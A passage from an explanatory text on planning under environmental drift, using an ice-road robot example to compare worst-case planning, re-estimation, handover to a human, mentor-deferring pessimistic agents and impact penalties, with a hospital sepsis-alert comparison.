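Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that does use a speed limit. They assume that for every state s and action a,

W₁(pₜ(· | s, a), pᵤ(· | s, a)) ≤ L · |t − u|

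where pₜ and pᵤ are the transition probabilities at times t and u. W₁ is the Wasserstein (transport cost) distance between them, and L is the fastest rate at which the law can change. They put a similar limit on changes in the reward.

At each decision the agent receives a snapshot, an exact model of the world at that moment with no information about what comes next. It then searches its possible plans, assuming for a step k moves ahead the worst law within distance L · k of the snapshot. The range of laws it considers therefore widens for later moves. After moving, it gets a new snapshot and starts again.

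To produce the worst law, the adversary moves as much probability as the limit allows from the outcomes in the snapshot to the worst next state. To keep the search manageable, Lecarpentier and Rachelson compare each future law only with the snapshot, not with the law one step earlier. The imagined world can therefore change faster between two later steps than the real one could, which makes the agent somewhat too cautious.

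One test of the method used a bridge with holes beside it and a goal at each end, the right-hand one closer. At first every move worked as intended, but over time the agent became increasingly likely to slip sideways on one side of the bridge, either the left or the right depending on the test. An agent that planned from the snapshot alone always started to the right, so it did well when only the left side became slippery and badly when the right side did. The cautious agent always started to the left, and its results varied much less. Across the worst 5% of runs, it did better on average than even an agent that knew in advance how the bridge would change, because that agent was maximizing its average reward over all runs.

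The test was small, with a search only six moves deep. The number of branches grows exponentially with depth, and Lecarpentier and Rachelson say the method needs too much computation to scale up as it stands.

On the ice road, an exact snapshot every week would be enough for the robot to earn the full 1.41 points. The drift limit becomes useful when a decision commits the robot for more than a week. Suppose each trip includes a return crossing three weeks later, with another load worth as much as the first. In week 5 the snapshot shows a risk of 0.10, so a robot that expects no change values the two crossings at 0.10 each and sets out. A robot that allows for the risk rising by up to 0.01 a week expects a risk of up to 0.13 on the way back. It values that crossing at −0.17 and the whole trip at −0.07, so it stays on shore, which is the right decision with this thaw.

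### Estimating the risk again

In practice the robot has to estimate the current risk. Suppose it does so weekly and adds a margin of 0.02 for error. If its estimates are right, it crosses in week 4, when the estimate of 0.09 plus the margin is 0.11, because a crossing at that risk is still worth +0.01. In week 5 the total is 0.12, so it stops. It misses only the last two worthwhile crossings, worth 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 points, and earns 1.30 over the ten weeks.

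That is far better than the 0.46 earned with the drift budget, but the robot needs a lot of data. If it counts losses over n crossings, the standard error of its estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a margin of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01. When p is 0.05, getting the standard error that low takes 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or 475 crossings. At one crossing a week, the robot would need more than nine years. When p reaches 0.10, it needs 900 crossings.

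Using older crossings doesn't help much, because the risk was lower then. An average over the previous three weeks describes the ice of two weeks ago, so it is too low by 0.02, which is the whole margin. Including older data makes the estimate more precise but less current. Re-estimation therefore relies on the law changing slowly compared with the rate at which data arrive. A fleet of 475 robots on the same road could collect data fast enough, but a single robot couldn't.

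Collecting the data also means losing loads, about 24 of them over 475 crossings at a risk of 0.05. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter raise a general version of this objection to robust planning in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Such methods often assume that the agent already approximately knows all the transition probabilities. To learn them, it would have to observe every failure that the cautious policy is supposed to avoid.

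Waiting creates the opposite problem. Once the robot stops crossing, it gets no more evidence about the risk. If a hard frost in week 8 makes the road safe again, the robot will still stay on shore because it is relying on its last estimate.

Adding ice thickness to the model also means the robot needs less new data, because a crossing on thick ice two winters ago is still evidence about thick ice today. This works until something other than thickness changes the risk, such as a crack or a current under the ice.

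### Noticing that no law in the set fits

An agent can also keep its original plan and check whether its observations still fit. If they are very unlikely under every law in the set, the agent stops and hands control to a person. This method doesn't assume a limit on how fast the environment drifts, but the change has to be large enough to show up in the data before it does too much harm.

Suppose the robot hands over after losing loads in two consecutive weeks. If the risk stayed at 0.10, the edge of the set, the probability of a handover within ten weeks would be 0.080. With the thaw, it is 0.092. So the robot usually doesn't hand over during the thaw, and when it does, the handover is only weak evidence that the risk has left the set.

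More data helps, but mostly in detecting large changes. Suppose 100 loads cross every week and the robots hand over if they lose 18 or more. When the risk of losing a load is 0.10, this rule gives a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. In week 10, when the true risk is 0.15, the chance of an alarm is still only about 24%. If the risk had jumped to 0.30 overnight, the alarm would almost certainly have sounded in the first week.

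The sepsis alerts were a case of sudden change, and nurses noticed within weeks. Slow drift is much harder to see. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. A nurse on a single ward would have been unlikely to notice one extra missed case per hundred patients, spread over a decade.

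The robot learns at once whether a load has gone through the ice, but a hospital may take much longer to establish whether an alert was right. It could monitor the number of alerts, which is available immediately, but as the Michigan case showed, it can't tell from that number whether the patients are sicker or the model is wrong. This is a good reason to hand over to a person, who can examine a patient or drill a hole in the ice.

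The person has to be available, though. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both the alert study and the letter about the Michigan shutdown, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. People can likewise answer only so many calls for help from robots, and a widespread thaw would make all the robots call at once. A robot also needs a safe way to stop, which it may not have if the alarm sounds when it is halfway across the lake.

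### An agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter combine worst-case planning with handing over control. Their agent starts with a collection of possible world-models and a probability for each, and it updates these probabilities with every observation instead of waiting for an alarm. A model's predictions can depend on the whole history, so the collection can include one model in which the risk is always 0.05 and another in which it rises by 0.01 every week.

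At each step, the agent adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across that set. Suppose the ice robot assigns a probability of 90% to stable ice, 8% to the true thaw, and 2% to a fast thaw of 0.03 a week. If its first crossings are all safe, it behaves as follows.

| Threshold β | Models the robot plans against | When it stops crossing |
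|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | stable ice | never |
| 0.95 | stable ice and the true thaw | week 7 |
| 0.99 | all three | week 3 |

With β = 0.95 the robot stops exactly when it should, although it considers a thaw unlikely. Six safe crossings reduce the probability of the true thaw model only from 8% to about 7%, so that model stays in the set. But this result depends on a lucky choice of β. With β = 0.80 the robot ignores the thaw, and with β = 0.99 it gives up four worthwhile crossings.

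Such a cautious agent may never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior from its current beliefs, then calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero. The more the mentor might improve on the agent's plan, the more likely the agent is to defer.

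Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given class. The designer doesn't have to list the events. For example, if the class includes a load going through the ice, and this has never happened, the robot probably won't be the first to cause it.

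The proofs assume that one of the agent's models, from the start, is the true world with all its later changes. They don't limit how fast the world may change. If the robot has no model in which a crack opens in week 8, the proofs don't apply to a lake where one does. Cohen and Hutter point out that the assumption would be harmless if the collection of models contained every world a computer could simulate, but no real agent could plan with such a collection. A practical version would have a much shorter list of models, and somebody would have to think to include one in which the crack opens.

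In a world that drifts, the agent's falling probability of asking is reassuring if the agent has learned how the lake behaves, including how it changes. But if the agent has only seen many quiet weeks and its list of models is incomplete, it may have almost stopped asking by the time the ice cracks.

### Using an impact penalty as well

All of these methods respond to change from any source, while an impact penalty reduces only the change the agent causes. A designer can use both, and the penalty can reduce the resources the other method needs.

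Suppose again that every fast crossing permanently thins the ice and adds 0.005 to the risk. A designer who can't rely on the robot to drive slowly needs a drift budget of 0.015 a week instead of 0.01. The upper limit on the risk in week 1 is then 0.115, a crossing is worth −0.035 in the worst case, and the robot never sets out. If an impact penalty makes the robot drive slowly, a budget of 0.01 is enough, and it can make the first crossing, which is worth 0.46 points on average.

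Low impact also makes the data easier to interpret. If the robot drives slowly and losses still rise, the ice is probably thinning for some other reason. When the robot drives fast, the designer has to work out how much of the increase the robot caused.

When the robot updates its model, it has to recompute both sides of the comparison that sets the penalty. Suppose a truck is parked on the ice and the robot has nothing to do with it. The new model gives the truck a 15% chance of falling through, but the stored baseline still has the old figure of 5%. The robot is then penalized for a difference of 10 percentage points that it didn't cause. If it uses the new model to predict both the baseline and the result of its own action, the difference disappears.

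The penalty's weight may also need updating. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* found that a fixed penalty weight became miscalibrated in a gridworld with seasons.

### Where the methods conflict

An agent that responds to drift has to act, and an impact penalty can discourage the response. As we have seen, the inaction baselines can penalize the robot for corrective action such as flooding the road. They can also penalize it for gathering information, because drilling test holes or sending trial loads to re-estimate the risk changes the lake in ways that inaction would not. A heavy penalty therefore makes the robot less likely to find out that its model is wrong. The designer could exempt tests from the penalty, but would then have to define a test narrowly enough that the robot can't pass off ordinary deliveries as trials.

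Handing over to a person can also count as impact. If the robot calls her out onto the lake, she leaves her house and drills holes, which she would not have done without the call. If handing over is the baseline, asking for help adds nothing to the penalty, but every crossing the robot makes without asking counts as a deviation. Under a heavy penalty, the robot will then call her every week, which would be fine for one robot but not for a few hundred.

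The order of the calculations also matters. The robot parked on the ice stayed until week 3 because an impact penalty of 0.3 points discouraged it from moving. The designer could instead first rule out any action that could lose more than 0.2 points in the worst case, not counting the penalty, and then use the penalty only to choose among the remaining actions. Staying loses 0.16 points in week 1 and 0.32 in week 2, so the robot would have to leave in week 2, however large the penalty. If the limit also allowed for another week of drift, the robot would leave in week 1. This order works only if the designer also applies the worst case to doing nothing, instead of assuming that waiting is safe.

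The starting-state baseline can also make drift harder to detect. A robot that floods the road every week to avoid the penalty keeps the risk at 0.05, so its losses match those in training. Re-estimating the risk from recent crossings still gives 0.05, and the drift goes undetected while the ice underneath keeps thinning. If the pump fails in week 10, the risk jumps from 0.05 to 0.15 from one crossing to the next, with no warning in the record of losses. To detect the drift, the robot would have to measure the thickness of the ice before flooding it.
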